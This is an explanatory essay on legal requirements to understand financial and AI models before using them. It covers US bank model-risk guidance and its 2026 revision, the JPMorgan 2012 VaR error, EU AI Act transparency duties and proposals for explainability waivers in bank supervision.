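# Legal Requirements to Understand a Model Before Using It, and What They Show for Frontier AI

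## How a law can make the use of a model depend on understanding it

An understanding requirement is a rule that lets an organisation use a model only if specified people can explain its design, outputs or limits. US bank regulators advise banks to have independent reviewers examine a model's design before relying on it. US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, or tell them they may ask for those reasons. The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell certain AI systems to make those systems clear enough for users to interpret. Other laws require a different kind of evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices on evidence that they are safe and effective. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools once an independent auditor has compared the tools' results across groups of people.

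These rules are relevant to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because the companies that build them cannot trace most of the models' outputs to reasons a person can follow. Should developers wait to deploy a model until they understand it? And have existing rules that impose this kind of condition worked?

Regulators and lawmakers had different reasons for making these rules. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, cared about reliability. In 2001, when it was preparing to let banks calculate their capital with their own models, it wrote that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well could give no confidence in the resulting estimates of default. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, quotes that passage and adds a concern that discrimination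 can go unnoticed in a model nobody can explain. The US Congress was concerned about people who were refused credit. The legislative history of its 1976 credit amendments, quoted at the start of Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives the example of a refused applicant who learns that the reason was a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

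A rule can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. An applicant learns something useful from a letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason for the bank's decision, but the letter doesn't help the bank judge whether its model will remain reliable in a recession.

### A scorecard and a neural network

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theories.

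A scorecard is about the simplest kind of model. It gives a credit applicant points for each of several factors and adds them up. Suppose a lender awards up to 40 points for payment history, up to 35 for low debt relative to income and up to 25 for length of residence, and lends to anyone with 60 or more. An applicant who gets 35, 12 and 8 has 55 points, so the lender refuses. Simple subtraction shows that the applicant lost 23 points on debt, 17 on residence and 5 on payment history. Although the calculation is only addition, the scorecard is a model because it is based on a statistical study of which past borrowers repaid.

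A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers known as weights, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a simple non-linear step. A common choice is to pass the sum on if it is positive and to pass on zero otherwise:

$$h=\max(0,\;w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b)$$

The units in the next layer take these outputs as inputs, and the last layer produces the estimate, such as a probability of default. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of past cases.

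A small credit network with 50 inputs and two inner layers of 100 units each has 15,301 weights and constants, and the lender can print them all. For any single applicant, some of the 200 inner units output zero and the others pass on their sums. Once that pattern is fixed, the network reduces (apart from a final rescaling) to a scorecard, a weighted sum of the 50 inputs. But a different applicant activates a different set of units and so gets a different scorecard. An extra year of residence may raise one person's score and lower another's, and there are far too many possible patterns for anyone to list.

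This is why the network is opaque even though every weight is visible. A reviewer can check each step of the arithmetic and still have no explanation of how the network treats residence that is true for all applicants and short enough to hold in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once, whereas GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. Language models also choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs.

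Opacity comes in degrees, though. A patient person could trace a network of five units, while most readers could not follow a scorecard with hundreds of overlapping factors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that when a supervisor assesses whether a model is explainable, the answer may well be "yes, to a certain extent".

### Opacity from complexity, secrecy and lack of skill

Even the three-factor scorecard is opaque to a bank if the vendor that sold it keeps the points secret. This kind of opacity is common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, half of the firms that responded had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, while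 Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to rest on the best information available.

Lack of skill is a separate problem. A loan officer with no training in statistics may be unable to judge a fully disclosed scorecard, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors' staff may struggle even with models that are simple by design.

A law can directly address secrecy by requiring disclosure, and lack of skill by requiring training or qualified staff. Neither requirement solves the problem of complexity. The developers of a large neural network have all the weights and as much expertise as anyone, but they still cannot fully explain why it gave a particular output. When complexity is the obstacle, a rule-maker can require a simpler model, accept approximate explanations that may be inaccurate or unstable, or settle for some other kind of proof.

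### The parts of an understanding requirement

A law that makes the use of a model depend on understanding it has to specify who must understand the model, what they must understand about it, what counts as proof, when someone checks, and what happens if the proof is missing.

The people who must understand the model may be its developers, independent reviewers, users, supervisors or the people its decisions affect. In banking, the independent reviewers matter most. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) says it is not enough for developers and users to understand and accept a model, because the whole bank bears the risk. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model's approval and enough influence to force changes. The guidance carries text that US regulators first issued in 2011 and replaced in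 2026.

EU trading rules divide knowledge of a firm's algorithms among its staff. *General Organisational Requirements*, a chapter of the 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of the algorithms and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act lets an affected person obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, the body that uses the system.

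What these people must understand also varies widely. They may need an account of the design, which covers how the model works in general and why its makers built it that way, or an account of one decision, which covers why a particular applicant got a particular result. An account of one decision can include little detail. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the US credit rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

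People can know a model's limits without seeing how it works inside. A lender can learn from test results that its network does badly on self-employed applicants without knowing why. Much of the AI Act's transparency duty concerns this kind of knowledge. *Article 13* in the European Commission's edition lists what a system's instructions must contain, including its purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable". *Article 14* in the same edition requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

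Proof can be design documents, test reports, a reviewer's findings or a letter to the applicant. In bank regulation, most of it comes from validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected and finding where it fails. For the scorecard, a validator can ask why residence deserves 25 points and compare past scores with later defaults. The comparison works just as well for the network, but the question about residence has no short answer there.

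It also matters who judges the proof. *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition, as worded before amendments in 2026, lets the provider (the company that develops the system and places it on the market) assess its own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists.

Whether a rule keeps a model out of use until it is understood depends on when the rule applies. The 2011 bank text called for banks to validate a model before first use, review it at least once a year, and validate it again after any material change. The trading regulation, in the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), likewise requires a firm to settle its methods of development and testing before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. The credit rule applies after the model is in use, since a lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant.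 Formally, nobody has to approve the model first, but a lender that cannot identify the true reasons for its refusals cannot lawfully refuse anyone with that model. The duty to state those reasons honestly in the letter therefore limits which models a lender can choose.

Under the 2011 text, if validation found significant deficiencies, a bank was to forbid use of the model or permit it only under very tight constraints, and it was to reject a model whose faults could not be fixed. Where validation was not feasible, for instance because the bank had too little data, the FDIC text called for a warning to users and senior management and for compensating controls, such as usage limits or closer monitoring. The 2026 text is less strict because an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete.

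### Two substitutes for understanding

Performance evidence is test or trial results that show how well a system does its stated task, regardless of how it works internally. For example, a lender could run its network on 10,000 old loans not used in training and count how often it was right. This method suits opaque models, and medical device reviewers rely heavily on it.

Testing a model against outcomes can miss problems that arise only in conditions the data don't cover. Loans take years to go bad, and according to the 2011 bank text, risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times because the data contain no crisis. Understanding the model is supposed to cover that gap. A reviewer who knows that a model relies on rising house prices can foresee trouble before any borrower defaults. But a reviewer's sense of what is reasonable can also be wrong. Dutch financial supervisors, whom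 Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, point out that AI models sometimes give unintuitive results that are better estimates than those of traditional models, so a rule that demands intuitive results may exclude the more accurate model.

The other substitute is a limit on the damage a model can do. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires every firm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. In banking, output floors stop a bank's own model from pushing its capital requirement below a set level. Such limits work even if nobody knows why the model went wrong, but they depend on someone noticing in time or on a cap that binds automatically. They also rarely undo harm. For example, trades that have already gone through stay on the firm's books after it cancels its remaining orders.

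Most regimes rely on both understanding and a substitute for it. Bank guidance combines a review of the model's design with outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The trading rules combine compliance staff's knowledge with the kill switch.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Force | Who must understand | What | Proof | When | If proof is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
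| US bank model-risk guidance (2026) | Guidance | Independent reviewers and users | Design and limits | Validation | Usually before first use, then ongoing | Usage limits or closer monitoring |
| US reasons for credit denials | Binding law | Refused applicant | One decision | Accurate principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application | Breach of credit law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, not yet applicable | Deployers and human overseers | Outputs and limits | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | Before sale and after substantial changes | No lawful sale |
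| EU rights to an explanation | Binding law | Affected person | One decision | Meaningful explanation | After the decision, on request | Complaint or court claim |
| US medical device review | Binding law | Nobody, as to inner workings | Safety and effectiveness | Test or trial results | Before sale | No authorisation |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Binding law | Compliance staff | General operation | Staff knowledge and testing | Before deployment or substantial update | Breach of trading rules |
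| New York City bias audits | Binding law | Nobody, as to inner workings | Differences between groups | Independent audit | Within the year before use | No lawful use |

The bank guidance is the only entry that is not legally binding, and since April 2026 it has had little force of any kind. The Federal Reserve states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because regulators consider both novel and fast-changing.

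The AI Act is binding, but EU lawmakers postponed its high-risk duties in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. So as of December 2026, neither text makes the use of a large language model depend on anyone's understanding of it.

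## Conceptual soundness review in US bank guidance

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the guidance that governed bank models for the next fifteen years. The Federal Reserve filed it as SR 11-7 and the OCC as OCC 2011-12. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted it with technical changes in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that rescinded the guidance.

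The OCC's 2000 guidance concentrated on validation. The 2011 text also covered how banks build models, how staff use them and who has authority over them, because a model can do harm if it contains errors or if people use it for a purpose or market it doesn't suit. For example, a scorecard that works for car loans may mislead a bank that applies it to small businesses.

### How a bank validated a model

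Developers first had to state the model's purpose and document its theory, mathematics and approximations. The regulators wanted this documentation to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. Developers also had to justify any proxy they used for data they lacked, and compare their approach with alternatives. For a scorecard that awards points for length of residence, the documentation would explain why length of residence should predict repayment, which past borrowers the evidence came from, and how the model performed with an alternative such as length of employment.

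Independent validators then examined the file. This review was the main occasion for effective challenge, which, according to the Federal Reserve, depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators were generally expected to have no part in building or using the model. They needed technical skill, familiarity with the business, and a manager senior enough to get faults fixed. A bank could show that validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of a validation. The regulators did not trust users to do this job. A trader or loan officer may complain about an output that hurts them, but according to the guidance adopted by the FDIC, users are less likely to question one that benefits them.

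The first part of validation was a review of the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and construction. Validators assessed the developers' evidence and ran further tests where needed. They checked that the data reasonably represented the bank's portfolio or market conditions, and that the developers' judgements agreed with published research and sound industry practice.

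Two kinds of test supported this review. In a sensitivity analysis, validators change an input slightly and check that the output moves by a plausible amount. A large jump suggests an unstable model, and changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. In a stress test, they push the inputs to extreme values to find where the model stops working. Banks that bought a model from a vendor often could not see its code, so the regulators told them to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, which compares a model's results with those of another model or data source.

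Once a model was in use, the bank had to keep monitoring it. Staff checked that incoming data were still accurate and that only approved people could alter the code. The regulators warned that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to model risk. They also told banks to study overrides, cases in which staff set aside a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were often a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

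The last part was outcomes analysis. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which a bank compares forecasts with what happened during a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators did not accept testing on a holdout sample as a substitute. Developers set this sample aside from the original data, and it usually covers the same years as the rest, so it reveals little about new conditions. For long-term loans, banks could also watch early-warning measures, but only in addition to the full back-test.

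The guidance made the bank itself responsible for keeping seriously deficient models out of use, and did not require a regulator to approve each model. The bank's risk-control staff could restrict a model's use. They could also grant temporary exceptions from normal validation, subject to deadlines and limits on use. Internal auditors checked that validations took place on time.

### A default model that passes its back-test

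This example shows what reviewing a model's design can add to testing its accuracy. Suppose a bank makes mortgage loans in a country where house prices have risen steadily for ten years. Its developers estimate each borrower's chance of default from credit history, income and monthly payment. They also try house-price growth as an input, but drop it because it hardly varied over the decade and didn't improve the model's fit.

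The finished model forecasts that 0.5% of the bank's 20,000 borrowers will default in the following year, which is 100 people. In fact 104 default. If defaults are independent of each other, the range that chance alone would produce about 95% of the time is

$$100\pm1.96\sqrt{20{,}000\times0.005\times0.995}\approx100\pm20$$

so the result is well inside it, and the model passes.

Now a validator asks why borrowers default. Many lose their homes only when two things go wrong together: they can no longer afford the payments, and they can't sell the house for enough to repay the loan. On this theory,

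$$\text{default rate}=\text{share in difficulty}\times\text{share of those who cannot sell}$$

While prices are rising, perhaps 5% of borrowers get into difficulty in a year and only 10% of those are unable to sell, which gives the observed default rate of 0.5%. In a recession with falling prices, the figures might be 8% and 75%. The default rate would then be 6%, or 1,200 borrowers, twelve times the forecast.

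The validator has several chances to find this fault during the conceptual soundness review. The data contain no year of falling prices, so they don't represent the conditions in which the bank could lose the most. The rival theory includes a factor that the model lacks. When the validator tries to run a stress test with house prices down by 20%, the forecast stays at 100 defaults, because the model has no input for house prices.

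A bigger back-test would not have revealed the problem. The bank's 20,000 borrowers all lived through the same year in the same housing market, and defaults are not independent when prices fall. Reading the model's forecast pessimistically doesn't help much either, because its 99th percentile is about 123 defaults, barely a tenth of the recession figure. The regulators warned in 2011 that an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be conservative if the distribution itself is wrong.

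The bank could rebuild the model with data from an earlier downturn or another country. Until then it could cap its mortgage lending or hold extra capital.

The review works here because the validator thought of house prices. Someone who shared the developers' belief that prices would keep rising could have read the same file and approved the model. The guidance offered limited protection against this error because validators were to judge a model's design partly against industry practice, and a whole industry can make the same mistake.

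### JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model

Less than ten months after the regulators issued the guidance, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that badly understated the risk of a portfolio that was about to lose billions of dollars. The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. It belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out.

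The bank tracked this risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in this case 5%. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{VaR}_{95\%}\approx1.645\,\sigma$$

If a model halves the estimated volatility, it also halves the VaR. The VaR is not an upper limit on the portfolio's losses on the remaining 5% of days, or over several bad months.

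The OCC (2013) found in a consent order that the CIO's trading strategy pushed its VaR over the bank's limits in the first quarter of 2012. The bank temporarily raised its firmwide limit. In late January its Model Review Group, which was responsible for validation, approved a new VaR model for the CIO, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found that the new model cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended even though the CIO had not reduced its positions.

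JPMorgan's full task force report, of January 2013, describes how the model worked in practice. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. The Model Review Group knew this and approved the model before the CIO had automated the process. After the bank had decided to stop using the model, it discovered a mistake in one of the formulas. The developer had meant to calculate the relative change in certain rates by dividing the difference between the new and old rate by their average. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

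$$\text{intended: }\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{(r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}})/2}\qquad\text{actual: }\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}}}$$

If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula divides the difference by the average of the two rates and gives a change of 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so it gives 4.8%, and every other change was also half its proper size. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered the VaR.

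The OCC (2013) put the bank's loss at more than $6 billion when it announced the order. The spreadsheet error did not cause the trading losses, and a correct VaR might not have stopped the trades. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so managers had plenty of other warnings. The new model removed the VaR warning just as it was becoming inconvenient.

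The head of the task force, Michael Cavanagh, blamed the bank's failure to apply the requirement rather than the requirement itself. In IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*, he cites "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes. The full report supports this view. It found that the reviewers had concentrated on the model's methodology and on test results that the CIO itself supplied, and had asked for only limited back-testing. The 2011 guidance had already warned about spreadsheets, called for back-testing, and told validators not to rely on a model's developer as their only source.

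The reviewers focused on methodology, and a review of methodology covers the model as the developers described it. Someone could fully understand the intended formula and find it sound while the spreadsheet calculated something else. To find this error, a validator had to test the model the bank was running, for instance by changing one rate by a known amount and comparing the result with a hand calculation.

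Still, the requirement was weak in that it relied on reviewers inside the bank to resist a business unit that badly wanted a lower risk figure. The regulators had foreseen that users would not question a favourable result, yet they did not ask for any outside check when a bank changed a model during a limit breach and its reported risk fell by half. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC received notice of both the breaches and the new model but did not follow up at the time.

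JPMorgan is a single case, and it is subject to selection bias. Banks don't generally publish the models their validators reject, so outsiders can see this system's failures much more easily than its successes.

### What the 2026 revision changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 text with a much shorter one, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new text keeps effective challenge, the review of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, but omits much of the earlier detail.

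| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Documented theory, generally with support from research and industry practice | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Sensitivity and stress tests | Expected where appropriate | No specific mention |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from developers and users | Enough independence for objectivity, with rigour more important than organisational structure |
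| First use | After validation, or with compensating controls if validation is not feasible | Generally after validation, but earlier with controls in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Serious faults | Ban, very tight constraints or rejection | Possible adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Spreadsheets | Warning that they are particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is outside the definition of a model |
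| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow the text | Banks should confirm that their practices conform | No supervisory criticism |

The change to the design review matters most for opaque models. In 2011 the regulators treated benchmarking as a useful addition to an account of the model's theory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now write that benchmarking or interpretability measures "may be more practical" for some models than evaluating their theory. Interpretability measures estimate, for example, how much each input contributed to an output. This change makes it easier to approve a model whose developers cannot briefly explain why it works, such as the machine-learning models that bank supervisors had been debating for years.

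These substitutes would not necessarily have caught the fault in the mortgage model. If the bank benchmarks it against a competitor's model built on the same ten years of rising prices, both will forecast about 0.5%. In 2011 the regulators cautioned that a close match with a benchmark can create a false degree of comfort. Measures of each input's contribution would correctly show that the model relies on credit history, income and payments, but they can't show the contribution of house prices, which aren't in the model. A validator would still need a theory of default to notice that house prices were missing.

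The new text also makes it easier for a bank to use a flawed model. It does not tell banks to bar or reject a model with severe faults, and it adds an exception for urgent business needs. To use the exception, a bank should inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and set suitable controls. JPMorgan's CIO could have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its limit and wanted a new model quickly. Its model would still fall under the guidance because it applied statistical theory and went beyond simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but the new text drops the specific warning about spreadsheets.

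The revision also reduces the number of models that receive close attention. A bank may classify a model as immaterial because of its purpose and the small amount of business that depends on it, and then do little more than keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. Banks with $30 billion in assets or less are mostly outside the guidance, unless their models are unusually widespread or complex or they do business beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

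### The legal force that remains

The 2011 text was also guidance, not binding regulation, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. Davis Polk describes the 2026 wording as a deliberate departure from that stance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly more cautiously than the joint text, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. An examiner could therefore still mention a missing validation as part of a larger complaint.

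A footnote in the joint text preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices". That phrase comes from federal banking statute, which allows regulators to issue binding orders requiring a bank to stop such practices and correct their effects. To justify an order on this ground, the agency has to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe or unsound, not merely that it departed from the guidance.

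The 2013 case against JPMorgan rested partly on this ground. The OCC's findings included inadequate development and implementation of models, as Investment Executive reported, and the bank agreed to improve its model risk management without admitting or denying the findings. The agencies could bring a similar case today. But the OCC issued its order about a year after the Model Review Group approved the model, and by then the bank had already lost the money. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could object to a missing stress test while a model's forecasts were still accurate. An examiner who relies on the footnote has to show that the omission makes the bank unsafe, which is hardest to do while the model is still passing its back-tests.

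## How bank supervisors treated machine-learning models

The developer of a scorecard can document the theory behind it, as US regulators expected from 2011. This is harder for the many machine-learning credit models built by gradient boosting, which adds hundreds of small decision trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The developer chooses the data, the size of the trees and when to stop adding them, but the resulting model may rely on a combination of residence, income and two kinds of debt that nobody thought of in advance. The developer can document the whole procedure and still have no theory of why that combination predicts default.

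### The OCC's 2021 handbook

US supervisors did not ban such models. In August 2021 the OCC published a handbook for its examiners that listed credit underwriting, fraud detection and chatbots among banks' uses of AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, the OCC defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and what those decisions are. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. Examiners were also to check whether a bank considered explainability when rating its models' risk.

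The OCC therefore set no fixed minimum for how detailed an explanation of a model must be. A bank could accept a less detailed explanation of a marketing model than of one used to refuse loans.

The handbook also covered AI that might fall outside the definition of a model. The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, so a bank could argue that its chatbot, which produces text, was not a model. The OCC wanted controls to match the risk of the function the AI supported, however the bank classified it. In May 2022, OCC official Kevin Greenfield listed explainability first among four key AI risks in testimony to Congress, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*. The OCC rescinded the handbook in April 2026, on the day it issued the new model-risk guidance.

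### Generative AI after April 2026

The new guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies applies to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models", such as a boosted-tree model that estimates defaults. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank is supposed to use its own risk management practices to choose controls for these excluded systems.

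This boundary is odd if opacity is the concern. A bank that scores applicants with a network of 15,301 weights and constants has guidance on validating it, but a bank that uses a large language model to read loan files and recommend decisions has none. The language model may have billions of weights and come from a company that keeps its training data secret.

The agencies' caution is understandable, though. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found that some newer uses of generative AI may have no readily available right answers to test against. A bank can make up for the lack of a theory behind a boosted-tree model by comparing its forecasts with actual defaults, but it may have no similar outcome against which to check a language model's summary of a customer's complaint.

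In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, lists no such request. A contributor to American Banker wrote in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers have had to sort out many of their concerns about agentic AI for themselves.

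By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles already cover the rest.

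The framework focuses on the harm a system could do. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they give it and how closely humans oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Explainability is one of nine factors a bank could consider, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), which adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

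State officials want closer oversight. In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

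### The UK, the euro area and Canada

Since 17 May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its model-risk principles, SS1/23, to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so it can include language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA treats a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and riskier models get more frequent and intensive review. They call this somewhat ironic, because supervisors then care most about explainability in the models that lack it.

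The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a guide to internal models that covers only the models banks use to calculate capital. Understanding can be a real condition of using these models, because EU law requires banks to get permission first. The ECB added a section on machine learning to the guide in July 2025. It expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. EU capital law also requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", which Dutch supervisors fear could exclude accurate but surprising models.

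Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its revised guideline, E-23, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI models, and applies to insurers as well as banks. In the 2023 draft, OSFI explicitly expected validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. Among the national guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, only this draft included that explicit expectation.

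### What firms understand and how they constrain their models

In the Bank of England and FCA survey mentioned earlier, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of their AI, and 34% claimed a complete understanding. The firms rated themselves, and a firm could reasonably call its understanding "complete" if it knew what a system was for and how often it failed. The figures also don't show whether firms with a partial understanding had more trouble with their models.

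Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk. This is one of the most closely supervised uses of a model.

One way to make such a model easier to review is to restrict what it can learn. The best-known restriction is monotonicity, which means that raising a chosen input can never lower the score if everything else stays the same:

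$$x_j\le x_j'\;\Rightarrow\;f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_n)\le f(x_1,\dots,x_j',\dots,x_n)$$

In the small credit network described earlier, an extra year of residence could raise one applicant's score and lower another's. The lender can prevent this by requiring every weight on residence, and every weight in the later layers, to be zero or positive. No unit's output can then fall as residence increases, so the final score can't fall either. With boosted trees, the training software rejects any split that would make the score fall as residence increases.

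The reviewer now knows that a longer residence never counts against any applicant, but not how much length of residence matters, which still varies from one applicant to another. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural-network scoring system with constraints of this kind, designed so that lenders could give applicants logical reasons for a refusal.

Constraints can reduce accuracy if the real relationship changes direction. For example, borrowers who use none of their credit limit might default more often than those who use a little, while heavy users default most often. A model that must treat higher use as riskier can't reproduce that pattern. But a constraint can also stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and co-authors that would constrain credit models during training to improve both their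 predictions and their interpretability.

### The case for explainability waivers

Constraints won't make every useful model explainable. Writing for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should allow some that remain unexplainable.

It would be hard for a deep neural network to meet the existing rules if supervisors read them strictly, because nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs. Techniques that explain a model after training, such as SHAP and LIME, don't solve this. Their explanations may not match what the model did, may change sharply after a small change in the data, and may be plausible but misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Reading the rules strictly would therefore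 keep banks from using complex models, including some that could help them manage risk better.

The paper first suggests that supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs, including in scenarios with substantially different inputs. It also makes a bolder proposal, a waiver for a model that falls short of the explainability standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the model's use was.

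In return, the bank would accept compensating controls. These could include frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the model's results are stable and repeatable, along with continuous monitoring of outputs, stricter data governance and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

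These controls work best when errors show up quickly. A fraud model that starts blocking ordinary purchases will produce complaints within hours, but a mortgage model can approve bad loans for years before anyone sees an unusual number of defaults. Repeatability tests don't reveal slow errors like these, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the mortgage model with simpler models can also mislead if all of them were built on data from the same years, when few borrowers defaulted.

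Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about regulatory capital, the minimum financial cushion a bank must hold. They would allow complex models only to a limited degree, perhaps only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or with a higher output floor than Basel III, the current international standard, sets for traditional internal models. The Basel floor works on risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets adjusted for how risky they are:

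$$\text{RWA}=\max(\text{RWA}_{\text{model}},\;0.725\times\text{RWA}_{\text{standard}})$$

Suppose the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $50 billion. Under the 72.5% floor, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of the $4 billion it would need under its own model. If supervisors raised the floor to 85% for opaque models, it would need $6.8 billion. The paper does not propose a particular percentage.

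A higher floor reduces what a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, a gain that tempted JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. The drawback is that a bank with a truly better model also benefits less from it.

The waiver would probably be of little use for large language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that firms don't know how the underlying models were trained, and that the lack of explainability may limit these models to low-risk activities.

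### When a simple model is the worse choice

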